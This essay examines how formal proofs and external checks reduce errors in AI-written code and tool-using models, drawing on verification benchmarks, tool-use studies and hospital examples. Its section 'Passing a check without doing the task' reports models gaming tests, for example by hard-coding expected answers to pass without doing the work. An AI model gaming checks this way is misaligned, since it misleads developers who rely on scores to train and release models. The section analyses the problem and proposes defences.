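One bug was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives, about which no theorems had been proved. An archive's header gives the size of each compressed file, and the code requested that much memory without checking the number against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive whose header listed a size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program.

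The other was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. A 64-bit machine counts up to 2^64 − 1 and then starts again from zero, so if n is 2^64 − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read n bytes into them. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and every Lean proof about running code had assumed that the runtime was correct. The developers had a fix under review when the post appeared.

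The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the theorems may explain only part of it. Fuzzers mainly detect crashes and memory errors, and Lean's type system and runtime checks already prevent most memory errors in ordinary Lean code. The unproved archive code had no memory errors of its own either. The round-trip theorem rules out a failure that a fuzzer could easily miss, in which a file decompresses into the wrong data without triggering an error.

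### Bugs in other verified systems

Two older studies found the same pattern in larger systems. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and compared how the compiled versions behaved. If two versions of the same program behaved differently, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers.

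They also tested CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source program specifies. They found a few bugs in its front end, which had no proof at the time. It could also emit an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the formal description of the processor left out that limit. They found no bugs in the proved optimisation passes after about six years of processor time, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in its optimisation passes.

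In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy (2017) reviewed and tested three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that had been proved correct. Some made servers crash or return wrong results.

| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
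| Code connecting the verified part to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

The connecting code typically assumed something false about the outside world, such as how the operating system handles a large message. The researchers then built a testing tool for these boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Proof and testing evidently work well together, because testers can concentrate on the small part that the proof assumes is correct.

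In the error formula, coverage here means the share of failures that would come from faults in the proved code that the specification rules out. If that share is 90%, even a perfect proof reduces failures only tenfold, adding one nine of reliability. Any further gain has to come from improving the parser, the runtime and the network code.

### Proofs about chips

Hardware designers have used proofs routinely for longer than most programmers have. In 1994, missing entries in a lookup table made Intel's Pentium chip divide certain numbers wrongly, and Intel took a $475 million charge because flawed chips had to be physically replaced. Testing can't rule out such errors, because a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years.

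A solver can check the adder without trying each input. Engineers write one logical formula that is true exactly when the circuit's output differs from the specified sum, and the solver looks for an input that makes it true. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuit is correct for every input. Arithmetic suits this method because the specification is short and everyone agrees on it. In 2009, Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that formal verification had replaced much of the usual testing for the part of the Core i7 processor that executes instructions.

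A proof about a chip's design can't rule out a manufacturing defect or a bit flipped by radiation. It also covers only what the specification mentions. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that extracts secrets by measuring how long a processor's operations take. A chip could compute every result correctly and still be vulnerable, because the usual specification of its instructions did not cover timing.

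### How often AI writes verified code

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for both the code and a proof. For most tasks, models had five attempts and saw the error messages after each.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
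| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

These results are already out of date, mainly because the procedure for using the models has improved. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of them in 2025, and GPT-5.4, with the old procedure and no reasoning, solved 24.6%. When GPT-5.4 could reason, search Lean's library and build on its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3%. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini rose from zero to 36.6% with the new procedure. It therefore solved more tasks than GPT-5.4 did with the old one, at about the same cost ($26 against $24).

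VeriContest, a benchmark of about a thousand competitive-programming problems in Rust, shows which part of the work is hardest. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best scores on a single attempt:

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Write the code from a description | 92.18% |
| Write the specification from a description | 48.31% |
| Prove given code against a given specification | 13.95% |
| Do all three from a description | 5.29% |

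By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had solved the proving task. They translated the Rust code and specifications into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems at a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes each. They work for the company that makes the translation tool, but Lean's kernel accepted every proof, so readers mainly have to trust the translation. To test it, they ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 cases, and every output matched the original program's.

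The jump from 14% to 100% exaggerates the progress, because Opus 5.5 could submit each proof up to 40 times and correct it after each rejection. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 with the benchmark's original tools on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. Even if it had seen the published proofs, the improvement over five months was very large, and much of it came from retrying.

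Smaller models could prove most of the same theorems. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, proved 1,146, and Opus 5.5 proved the 179 that Luna failed on. The recorded cost for both was $643, compared with $1,792 for Opus alone, but the cost of some Luna sessions wasn't recorded. In a trial on ten theorems, however, the older and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 of its attempts, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at medium effort.

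Whole programs remain harder to prove correct. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) assembled 43 software projects with a total of 2,705 specifications. The best agent wrote code and proofs that met every specification in 27 projects, but no system tested completed ten of the others. The agents tended to work on each specification separately, although the hard ones needed shared intermediate results. They also rewrote functions in ways that broke proofs elsewhere in the project.

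Scores also depend on what counts as a proof. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), an agent using Claude Opus 5 at low effort solved 100 verification tasks under the benchmark's rules, but only 89 of the solutions passed a stricter rule about which axioms a proof may use. At a higher effort setting, 96 solutions passed the stricter rule.

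### Weak specifications

A model that writes both the specification and the proof can make its work easier by specifying very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list but whose specification is only "the result is at least 0". A function that always returns 0 satisfies this specification, so a verifier will correctly accept the proof, even though the function returns the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

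Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system that generates Dafny programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its answers to a standard set of coding problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a statement of what the output should be. For those programs, acceptance showed little more than that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a separately written specification. This last measure is harsh, because a postcondition can be good without such a reference, and the system's instructions never asked for one. Most of the programs also passed their tests, so they were usually right even though their correctness was unproven.

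The same researchers built a system that does require every proof to refer to a specification. Still, 11.5% of its fully verified Rust programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests, but weak specifications probably caused many of them.

Specifications that people wrote or translated also have this problem, though less often. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of solved tasks by hand, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations from another language.

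Some specifications are correct but omit an important requirement. The AI system in *AxDafny* (2026) produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems. When the researchers compiled those programs to Python and ran them under the competition's limits, 44 were too slow, 2 used too much memory, and 6 passed. The proofs were valid, but the specifications required correct answers and set no time limit.

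Other mistakes are hard to see even when read carefully. The cryptography company Succinct reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that Claude's proofs were valid but its definitions contained errors, especially in the order of "for every" and "there exists". "For every patient there is a safe dose" means something different from "there is a dose that is safe for every patient", yet the formal versions differ only in the order of two symbols. Succinct recommends that people write the definitions and statements by hand and leave the proofs to the model.

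Running the specification can catch some of these errors. The VeriContest benchmark turns each postcondition into a small program and tests it on both right and wrong answers to a problem. A postcondition that accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7 fails. Vempaty and colleagues applied the benchmark's full set of checks to 1,316 of their programs that had a proof and had passed their tests, and only 535 (41%) passed.

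### The cost of writing and maintaining proofs

Until recently, proofs took so much labour to write that they were confined to a few critical systems. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system). Klein and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* that its 8,700 lines of C needed about 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, including 9 spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The proof work uncovered 144 defects in the C code, after testing had found 16.

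AI has already greatly reduced this labour. In a talk in May 2026, de Moura described how Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain contracts. A borrow checker prevents two parts of a program from making conflicting use of the same data. With Claude's help, Sergey wrote 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days. That is between four and five times faster than the estimated five to six months without AI, though nobody did the same work without AI to test the estimate.

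Sergey still had to supply the ideas for the more novel parts. Similarly, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the verification company Galois, reports that Claude Code completed many complex steps alone but needed an expert to manage the project. lean-zip needed much less guidance, though it had a short published standard to follow and an existing program to copy.

Proofs also need maintenance. Speeding up a function can invalidate its proof even if the function's behaviour stays the same, because the proof follows the old code step by step. This matters for software that changes every week. Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library, SymCrypt, as its engineers write it, including new versions tuned for particular processors. De Moura says the burden of updating the proofs is real and unavoidable but has stayed manageable. A failed proof is also useful, because it may mean the new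 code is wrong.

Another way to limit the burden is to prove things about a simplified model. Amazon does this for Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. The model, written in Lean, is about a tenth the size of the production Rust code, and about 100 million random tests compare the two every night. Amazon releases a new version only when the model, proofs and tests are up to date. The theorems apply to the model, so confidence that the code customers run behaves the same way depends on the tests.

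### Software without a settled specification

A long-standing objection is that most software has no precise specification to prove it against. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that what people want from a program is informal, while the program is formal, so some step between them has to be informal, and no proof can cover that step. They also doubted that large programs would ever have neat specifications, because real requirements are full of exceptions and keep changing. Faster proving doesn't answer this objection, because a company that can't say precisely what its scheduling software should do gains little from a model that can write proofs in minutes.

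De Moura's essay offers a partial reply. People can write a slow program that is obviously correct and use it as the specification for a fast one. This works well for sorting a list or compressing a file, where a simple version exists. It helps less with a spam filter, because even a slow program that everyone agrees is correct would be hard to write.

A more modest approach is to prove only the properties that are clear. Google engineers have shown that one risky memory access in an image decoder always stays within bounds, without defining what a good image looks like. One of Cedar's theorems is that a rule forbidding access overrides any rule permitting it, whatever rules a customer writes. A hospital could prove that its scheduling software never books two patients into one operating theatre at the same time, even if its staff disagree about how long an urgent case may wait.

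## Errors that remain in the model's use of its tools

A child could get the wrong dose even if the hospital has a verified scheduler, a correct dose calculator and accurate records, because in most systems the language model decides when to use each tool and what to enter. For a child who weighs 20 kg and needs 15 mg per kilogram, the model has to make five decisions, and it can get any of them wrong.

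| Decision | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool | The model multiplies 15 by 20 itself |
| Which tool to call | It picks the calculator for adult doses |
| What arguments to enter | It enters 44, the weight in pounds |
| How to read the result | It reports a daily total as a single dose |
| What to do next | It answers without acting on a warning from the calculator |

Coverage depends on whether the model calls a tool, and mistakes in its other decisions about tool use add to the residual error. Tools would reduce errors equally for models of every size only if small models made these decisions as reliably as large ones.

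### Choosing a tool

In an AI agent, a model works through a task by calling tools repeatedly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that leading models are fairly good at picking the right function for a single request, but much worse at deciding whether to call a tool and at keeping track of a task over a long series of calls.

Some models refuse too often, while others too often choose the wrong tool. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), Gemini-2.0-Thinking had a refusal rate of 24.56% and a wrong-tool rate of 8.02%. For Grok-4, the rates were 3.72% and 24.07%. The two models have similar totals, but in a task involving drug doses, a refusal would be much safer than using the wrong tool.

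Neither specialised training nor greater size reliably prevented wrong-tool errors. Two models specialised for calling tools, xLAM-2-70B and Watt-8B, both had wrong-tool rates above 30%, although xLAM-2-70B has nearly nine times as many parameters.

The number of tools matters too. *ToolWeaver* (2026) tested a system that chooses from about 47,000 tools. Picking the wrong tool accounted for 71% of failures on the simplest group of tasks and 95% on the most complex. Bad arguments made up a smaller share of failures on the complex tasks, mainly because the system seldom found the right tool. A hospital assistant with six tools would have far less trouble picking the right one.

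Small models sometimes call tools that don't exist. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes how a model may invent a plausible name that follows the naming conventions in its training text. The model may also confuse similar tools, such as one that sends emails and one that sends text messages. The paper proposes renaming the tools to suit the model, which is a sensible fix for invented names but can't help when the model has misunderstood the request.

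### Entering the right values

*ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark of long mathematical tasks, distinguishes calls that break the required format from correctly formatted calls that contain a wrong value. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* found that wrong argument types and invented arguments were less common than other errors in every model it tested. Schemas, which can catch these two kinds of error, therefore address a fairly small part of the problem.

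In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) gave models a calculator, a Python interpreter and a code executor for simple tasks, such as sorting lists and finding averages, and for some harder algorithmic ones. When they read the failed answers, they found that models with under 14 billion parameters had mostly written broken expressions, such as "45 * 67 * 89 *", or chosen the wrong tool. One model called the calculator to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a disc-moving puzzle that needs a program.

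On the harder tasks, frontier models mostly failed because their code had the wrong logic. One program, for example, sorted a list from highest to lowest instead of lowest to highest. An interpreter rejects a broken expression but still runs a sort in the wrong order, so the larger models' mistakes are harder to catch. Even with tools, accuracy collapsed as the problems grew.

### Reading the result

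Electrical engineers use a program called SPICE to simulate circuits. *SPARC* (Sadia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about circuit diagrams in stages. One model call decides how many simulations the question needs. Other calls fill in the component values, the type of analysis and the measurements to report. SPICE then runs, and a final model call reads the output and answers the question. The system raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 46% to 83% on textbook-style questions and from 56% to 81% on questions generated from simulations.

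Sadia and colleagues assigned each wrong answer to one main cause:

| Cause | Textbook-style questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Misread a correct simulation | 29.4% | 30.4% |
| Wrong component values | 21.1% | 19.6% |
| Wrong type of analysis | 16.9% | 15.2% |
| Overwrote correct settings while fixing an error | 16.2% | 4.3% |
| Limits of the simulator | 10.6% | 21.7% |
| Wrong number of simulations | 5.6% | 8.7% |

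Misreading was the largest cause in both sets. If these shares hold for GPT-5.1, about 5% of all its answers to the textbook-style questions were wrong even though the simulation had run correctly. For example, a model might report the peak voltage when the question asks for the average.

These results also assume a correct written description of each circuit, since even a perfect SPICE simulation is little use if it simulates the wrong circuit. When GPT-5.1 worked from descriptions extracted automatically from the diagrams, its accuracy fell from 83% to 65% on the textbook-style questions and from 81% to 51% on the generated ones.

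### Deciding what to do next

A tool can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models 300 questions about small details in crowded images, such as the title of one book on a full shelf. The models could use a tool to crop and enlarge part of the image. For each model, they counted how many wrong answers the tool corrected and how many right answers it made wrong.

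| Model | Repaired | Spoiled | Average calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 129 | 15 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 111 | 11 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 20 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63 | 16 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26 | 17 | 1.6 |

The number of right answers that became wrong with the tool probably overstates the harm it did. No model got more than 18% right without the tool, so some of those right answers were lucky guesses that the model might have got wrong on a second attempt even without it. But the same tool corrected far fewer wrong answers for some models than for others.

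GPT-5.4 made three times as many calls as Gemini 3.1 Pro but corrected far fewer answers, so it evidently kept looking in the wrong places. Qwen3-VL often stopped too early or cropped the wrong area, despite having 235 billion parameters. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 56% with the tool, compared with 63% for the majority answer of three people.

### Code in place of an argument

A model can make every tool call correctly and still give a poor argument for its answer. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition math problems for which code is helpful but not enough. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% without a Python interpreter to 43.3% with one, and most of the gain came from two models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.

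The researchers then had GPT-5 judge the reasoning behind correct answers. With the interpreter, mistakes in algebra and arithmetic became less common. In nearly every model, however, unjustified steps, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies became more common, and fewer solutions were free of errors. In one example, a model derived the minimum of an expression step by step without tools, but with the interpreter it searched numerically and reported the smallest value it found. The answer was right, but such a search can't rule out a smaller value at a point it didn't check.

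The effect was modest. Solutions written with the interpreter left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution, compared with 46.2% for those written without it. But for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the models that gained most in accuracy, GPT-5 judged the solutions written with the interpreter to be better. Reasoning also got worse as models made more tool calls, though this may be partly because harder problems need more calls.

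A search that finds the right number is enough for someone who needs only the number, but an engineer who needs to know that a beam will hold under every permitted load also needs an argument showing that it will, because the search may have missed a load that would break it.

Telling the model to reason more helps only a little. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-4.1 to treat code results as hints, GPT-5 preferred GPT-4.1's reasoning more often, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. The model scored 24.6% without the code interpreter, so the added sentence removed most of the interpreter's benefit. Training on pairs of good and bad solutions worked better, raising accuracy slightly to 27.6%. In 58.2% of comparisons, GPT-5 preferred the trained model's solution to the original model's.

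### Mistakes over a long task

Suppose a model makes each of the five decisions correctly 99.9% of the time, independently. It then gets a whole call right with probability 0.999^5, or about 0.995. A task with 20 such calls succeeds with probability

0.995^20 ≈ 0.90

The model gets one call in 200 wrong, so it fails about one in ten tasks that take 20 calls. On tasks that take 100 calls, it succeeds 61% of the time. To complete 99% of the 20-call tasks, it would have to get about 99.95% of calls right, which is a tenth of its current error rate.

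If software detects 80% of the bad tool calls and the model then corrects them, the error rate per call falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, and the success rate over 20 calls rises to 98%. But software mostly catches calls that produce an error message. A wrong weight or a misread result goes undetected, and later calls build on it.

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, measured how such mistakes spread. In their artificial task, each tool takes a whole number and returns another, using constants that the model never sees. The model copies the result into its next call and picks the next tool by checking whether the number is odd or even. If it picks the wrong tool, it gets a wrong number, which may change its later choices.

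The researchers scored each model under two conditions. In the clean condition, they gave it a correct history before every call. In the other, it had to continue from its own earlier calls. If p is the share of correct calls with a clean history and g is the share with the model's own history, the share of ability lost to earlier mistakes is

L = 1 − g/p

These are the results for the two small models on tasks with six calls:

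| Model | Correct with a clean history | Correct with its own history | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 57.2% | 17.9% | 69% |
| ALLaM 2, 7 billion parameters | 47.5% | 15.0% | 68% |

With a clean history, the Llama model's accuracy fell only gradually as tasks got longer, from 70% on one call to 54% on eight. Most of the loss therefore comes from its own earlier mistakes rather than the longer text. With a clean history, every mistake by every model was a wrong choice of tool, and no model miscopied a number.

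The much larger Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, lost about 19% on six-call tasks, but it attempted only 12 of them, so the true figure could plausibly be from 6% to 35%. Qwen3.6-27B, which is less than half the size of Llama 3.3, made no mistakes in 298 calls. It reasons before it calls a tool, which may matter more here than size. Noorain and colleagues draw no conclusion about scale because the tasks were too easy for the larger models.

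They also warn that the scoring rule affects the result. They first counted a call as correct only if it matched a fixed reference. Across all tasks, four models made 869 calls after an earlier mistake in the same task, and none of those calls was correct. The rule made recovery practically impossible, so this result doesn't show that the models were unable to recover. The correct number depends on the hidden constants, so a model that had lost it could match the reference again only by chance, with odds of about one in 100,000. A model that corrected a fifth of its mistakes would have scored the same as one that corrected none.

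The researchers then rescored the same calls, counting each one as correct if it followed from the number the model actually had. On this measure, an earlier mistake made the Llama model 15% less likely to get a call right and ALLaM 32% less likely, though both estimates are very uncertain.

The loss of nearly 70% still affects the user, who gets a wrong final number however well the model continued from its mistake. But it is little evidence of how well a model recovers when recovery is possible. In a hospital, for example, a model can look up a patient's weight again if the first value seems wrong. Many tool benchmarks also compare calls with a fixed reference, so their results may not show how often models recover.

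Frontier models don't always recover from bad tool calls. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long, realistic tasks, found that most models succeeded less often when they made more tool-call errors, and the link was strongest for GPT-5. Hard tasks probably cause both more errors and more failures, so the errors themselves may explain only part of the link.

### Leaving the model fewer decisions

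The surest way to prevent the model from making bad decisions about using tools is to have ordinary software make those decisions. A hospital can have its software run the dose calculator on every prescription, so the model never decides whether to use a calculator or which one to use. This raises coverage to 100%, but only for tasks that software can recognise. It would work poorly for the image questions, where the model must decide where to look.

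Stricter argument types prevent some wrong values. If the calculator requires a unit with every weight, it can convert 44 pounds to 20 kg and reject 44 with no unit. A better design has the model enter only the patient's record number, and the calculator looks up the weight itself. The model could still enter another patient's number, but it has one value to get right instead of several.

Tools that give a model too much freedom can make its results worse. In the circuit study, Sadia and colleagues also let models write their own equations in Python and solve them. All five models did worse this way than with no tool, and none got more than 9% of the generated questions right. When GPT-5.1 wrote a complete SPICE program in one step, only 26% of its programs for the textbook-style questions ran, compared with 98% in the staged system.

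A developer can also steer models towards inspectable tools, whose workings a person can follow and correct. In *It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave each tool a penalty, which was higher if the tool was less robust, harder to debug or needed more complicated arguments. The penalty was 2 for a calculator, 7 for a simple statistical model, 20 for a neural text classifier and 30 for asking the language model itself. The prompt told the model to propose several plans and choose the one with the lowest penalty that would still be accurate.

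The tests covered five models and 13 types of question. In 61 of the 65 combinations, the chosen plans had similar or lower costs, and in 48 accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The results are encouraging, but accuracy sometimes fell, and the models were old, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The costs are also partly a matter of judgement. In one case, a model predicting which conference papers would be chosen for talks switched from the neural classifier to the simple statistical model, which was about as accurate. A person can read the simple model's weights and see why it made a prediction.

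Inspection helps most with mistakes that software can't detect. A pharmacist can quickly spot the wrong weight in a log that contains "15 mg/kg × 44 kg", but might miss the error if the log shows only "660 mg".

### Passing a check without doing the task

A check usually tests something narrower than what people want. A capable model may therefore produce an answer that passes without doing the task, just as verified software can meet a weak specification without doing what people want. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because rewards and retries favour any answer that passes, including wrong ones.

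A model's output can pass a check without being correct. This matters most for tests and scoring programs, because a test covers only a few cases and a scoring program often checks only the final output. A program that stores the expected answers to 20 tests passes all 20 but fails on everything else. Misleading scores also do harm beyond one answer, because developers use scores to train models and decide which ones to release.

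Even an honest model can score well on a test without using the skill it is meant to measure. Chen and colleagues replaced every enlarged crop with a black rectangle, so the tool returned no information. On V* Bench, an older test of the same skill, the nine models still scored between 76% and 87%, compared with 92% to 97% with real crops. The models could answer most of the questions from the full image or by guessing. On VisualNeedle, the same change cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 56% to 12%.

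More developers of tool benchmarks should run a control in which the tool returns nothing useful, since this takes little effort. If the score barely changes, it is poor evidence that the model can use the tool. Developers can also block the model's access to the scoring program, test on new cases and have people read a sample of the passing answers.

Although a larger model is better at finding right answers, it may also be better at finding wrong ones that pass a check, so there is little reason to expect scale alone to solve this problem.

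### What changes with model size

The tool experiment by Srivastava and colleagues is a fairly direct test of whether tools help all models equally. These are the error rates on their easier tasks:

| Model | Wrong without tools | Wrong with tools | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.5 times |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.9% | 1.1% | 3.4 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 3.9% | 2.6% | 1.5 times |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 25.2% | 10.3% | 2.4 times |
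| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2 times |

No model gained a full nine of reliability, which would mean a tenfold cut in its error rate, although a short program could do all of these tasks perfectly. The better models also tended to gain more. GPT-5-nano was wrong about 1.5 times as often as GPT-5 when neither had tools, and about 3.3 times as often when both did. The comparison with Llama and Phi-4 is less fair, because those open models had to request tools in plain text while OpenAI's models used a built-in interface. But the three GPT-5 models used the same interface, and the smallest still gained the least.

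The circuit results were very different. With the staged system, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on the generated questions rose from 22.0% to 80.6%, and GPT-5.1's rose from 55.8% to 81.4%. The gap between them nearly disappeared, probably because the system took over so many of the decisions. Both models still got about a fifth of the questions wrong.

Some of the remaining errors become less common as models grow. Larger models write fewer broken expressions and choose tools more reliably on simple tasks. *SymDiag* (2026), which sorted the reasoning errors of four models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, likewise found that arithmetic mistakes and missing premises decreased with size, but mistakes in the structure of an argument, such as applying a rule that doesn't exist, became more prominent.

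A type of error can become more prominent in larger models without becoming more common. If a small model makes 80 arithmetic and 20 logical mistakes in 1,000 answers, and a large one makes 5 and 15, the share of mistakes that are logical rises from 20% to 75% even though their number falls. Wrong logic, misread results and poor decisions about when to stop may therefore be declining with scale, but more slowly than broken syntax. They clearly persist in large models, though none of the frontier models in these experiments is newer than the spring of 2026.

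Tools therefore make errors independent of model size only where software makes the decisions as well as doing the calculation. A small model that only passes a record number to a fixed calculator could get doses right as often as a frontier model. But if the models have to work out from a page of notes which calculation the patient needs, the larger one will probably still do better.

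## Which high-stakes tasks can be checked from outside

Once a doctor has chosen a drug, ordinary software can set the dose from the patient's record. It can't confirm the choice of drug in the same way, because that depends on what is wrong with the patient. Most high-stakes jobs include both kinds of task, so an external check usually covers part of a job and someone has to judge the rest.

### Five conditions

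A check can bring an error class close to zero if the task meets five conditions:

1. People can state in advance what makes an answer correct.
2. A procedure can decide whether an answer is correct, at an acceptable cost.
3. The procedure gets its inputs from a trustworthy source.
4. The check covers the harms that matter.
5. The verdict comes before the action is irreversible.

A drug dose can be checked against a rule set in advance, such as "15 mg per kilogram, up to 1,000 mg". There is no such rule for "a sensible treatment plan", because two good doctors can disagree about a plan without either making a mistake.

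Some precise statements can't be checked, such as "This drug will not harm this patient within ten years." Other problems are far easier to check than to solve. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Finding the primes from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. This gap is helpful but not necessary. Checking the sum of two long numbers takes as much work as adding them, but a computer can do either almost instantly. The resources a check requires matter mainly in comparison with the harm it prevents.

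Inputs must be trustworthy because a procedure works only with the numbers it receives, as with the child whose weight in pounds was entered into the calculator as kilograms.

A check can also work perfectly but address only a minor cause of harm. Suppose wrong doses cause 30% of the serious harm from a hospital's prescribing, and wrong diagnoses and poor choices of drug cause the rest. A perfect dose check would still leave 70% of the harm.

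The time available for checking varies by task. A chip maker can spend weeks on a proof, because the design can't harm anyone until the chip is made. A bank has to check a transfer before the money leaves, and a car may have only a fraction of a second to check a decision. There also has to be something safe to do when an answer fails the check.

The AI researcher Jason Wei gives a similar list for choosing tasks to train AI on. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei (2025) argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The best tasks for training have answers that everyone agrees on, and a check that is fast, works on many answers at once, tracks quality closely and can rank one answer above another. Both lists include agreement on the answer and a workable procedure, but the needs otherwise differ. Training requires millions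 of verdicts, so a check that takes a week is too slow, though it would be fine for a chip design. A model can still be trained well with a check that is sometimes wrong, but in a hospital each wrong verdict may affect a patient's care.

Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties he lists. If he is right, models will improve fastest on many of the tasks where external checks already work, leaving fewer errors for those checks to catch.

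The table applies the five conditions to pairs of tasks within each field.

| Task | Check | Error class removed | Error left | Who supplies the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a dose, screening for interactions | Calculator, dose limits, interaction list | Wrong arithmetic, missed listed interactions | Wrong weight, unrecorded medicines | Regulators and pharmacists |
| Diagnosis | Only for parts, such as quoted test results | Misquoted results | Wrong conclusion | Nobody, for the whole task |
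| Citing a case | Lookup in court records | Invented cases and quotations | Real case that doesn't support the claim | Courts and legal publishers |
| Arguing a case | Only for formalities, such as deadlines | Missed formalities | Weak or misleading argument | Nobody, for the whole task |
| Computing tax or benefits | Program that applies encoded rules | Misapplied rules, wrong arithmetic | Wrong facts, wrongly encoded rules | Legislators, and whoever encodes the law |
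| Classifying the facts | Only for clear cases | Contradictory entries | Borderline cases | Officials and courts, case by case |
| Optimising a chip, writing cryptographic code | Solver or proof checker | Any departure from the specified function | Leaks and faults outside the specification | Engineers and standards bodies |
| Granting access | Program that applies a policy | Forbidden requests | Harmful requests that the policy permits | The organisation's security staff |
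| Designing a product | Only for measurable requirements, such as strength | Missed requirements | Product that people misuse or don't want | Nobody, for the whole task |
| Keeping a vehicle or aircraft within limits | Runtime monitor | Commands outside the limits | Wrong sensor readings | Engineers and regulators |
| Perceiving the scene | Comparison between sensors | Some faults in a single sensor | Objects that every sensor misses | Nobody, for the whole task |

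### Medicines

Software can screen for drug interactions by looking up every pair of a patient's medicines in a list of known interactions. A patient taking m medicines has m(m − 1)/2 pairs to check, or 45 for ten medicines. The program checks every pair, including any that a tired doctor might overlook. It will still miss an interaction with a herbal remedy that the patient never mentioned, and clinicians may dismiss a serious warning because so many others are trivial.

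Diagnosis fails the second condition most of the time. There is usually a fact about what is wrong with the patient, but often nobody can establish it when the doctor has to act, and sometimes nobody ever does. Where a laboratory test can settle the matter, as a culture does for some infections, the diagnosis becomes checkable, though someone has to pay for the test and wait for the result. Clinical calculators, which cut errors 5- to 13-fold in the study by Goodell and colleagues, help only after someone has decided which calculation the patient needs.

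Hospitals tried external checks on human workers long before language models. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon et al., 2010) studied an academic hospital as it introduced an electronic medication record with bar codes. Before giving a medicine, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the package, and the software compares both with the order. Observers watched 14,041 medicines being given, and reviewers read 3,082 transcribed orders.

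| Error | Without bar codes | With bar codes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying an order into the record | 6.1% | 0% | Eliminated |
| Giving a medicine, apart from timing | 11.5% | 6.8% | 1.7 times |
| Potentially harmful errors, apart from timing | 3.1% | 1.6% | 1.9 times |

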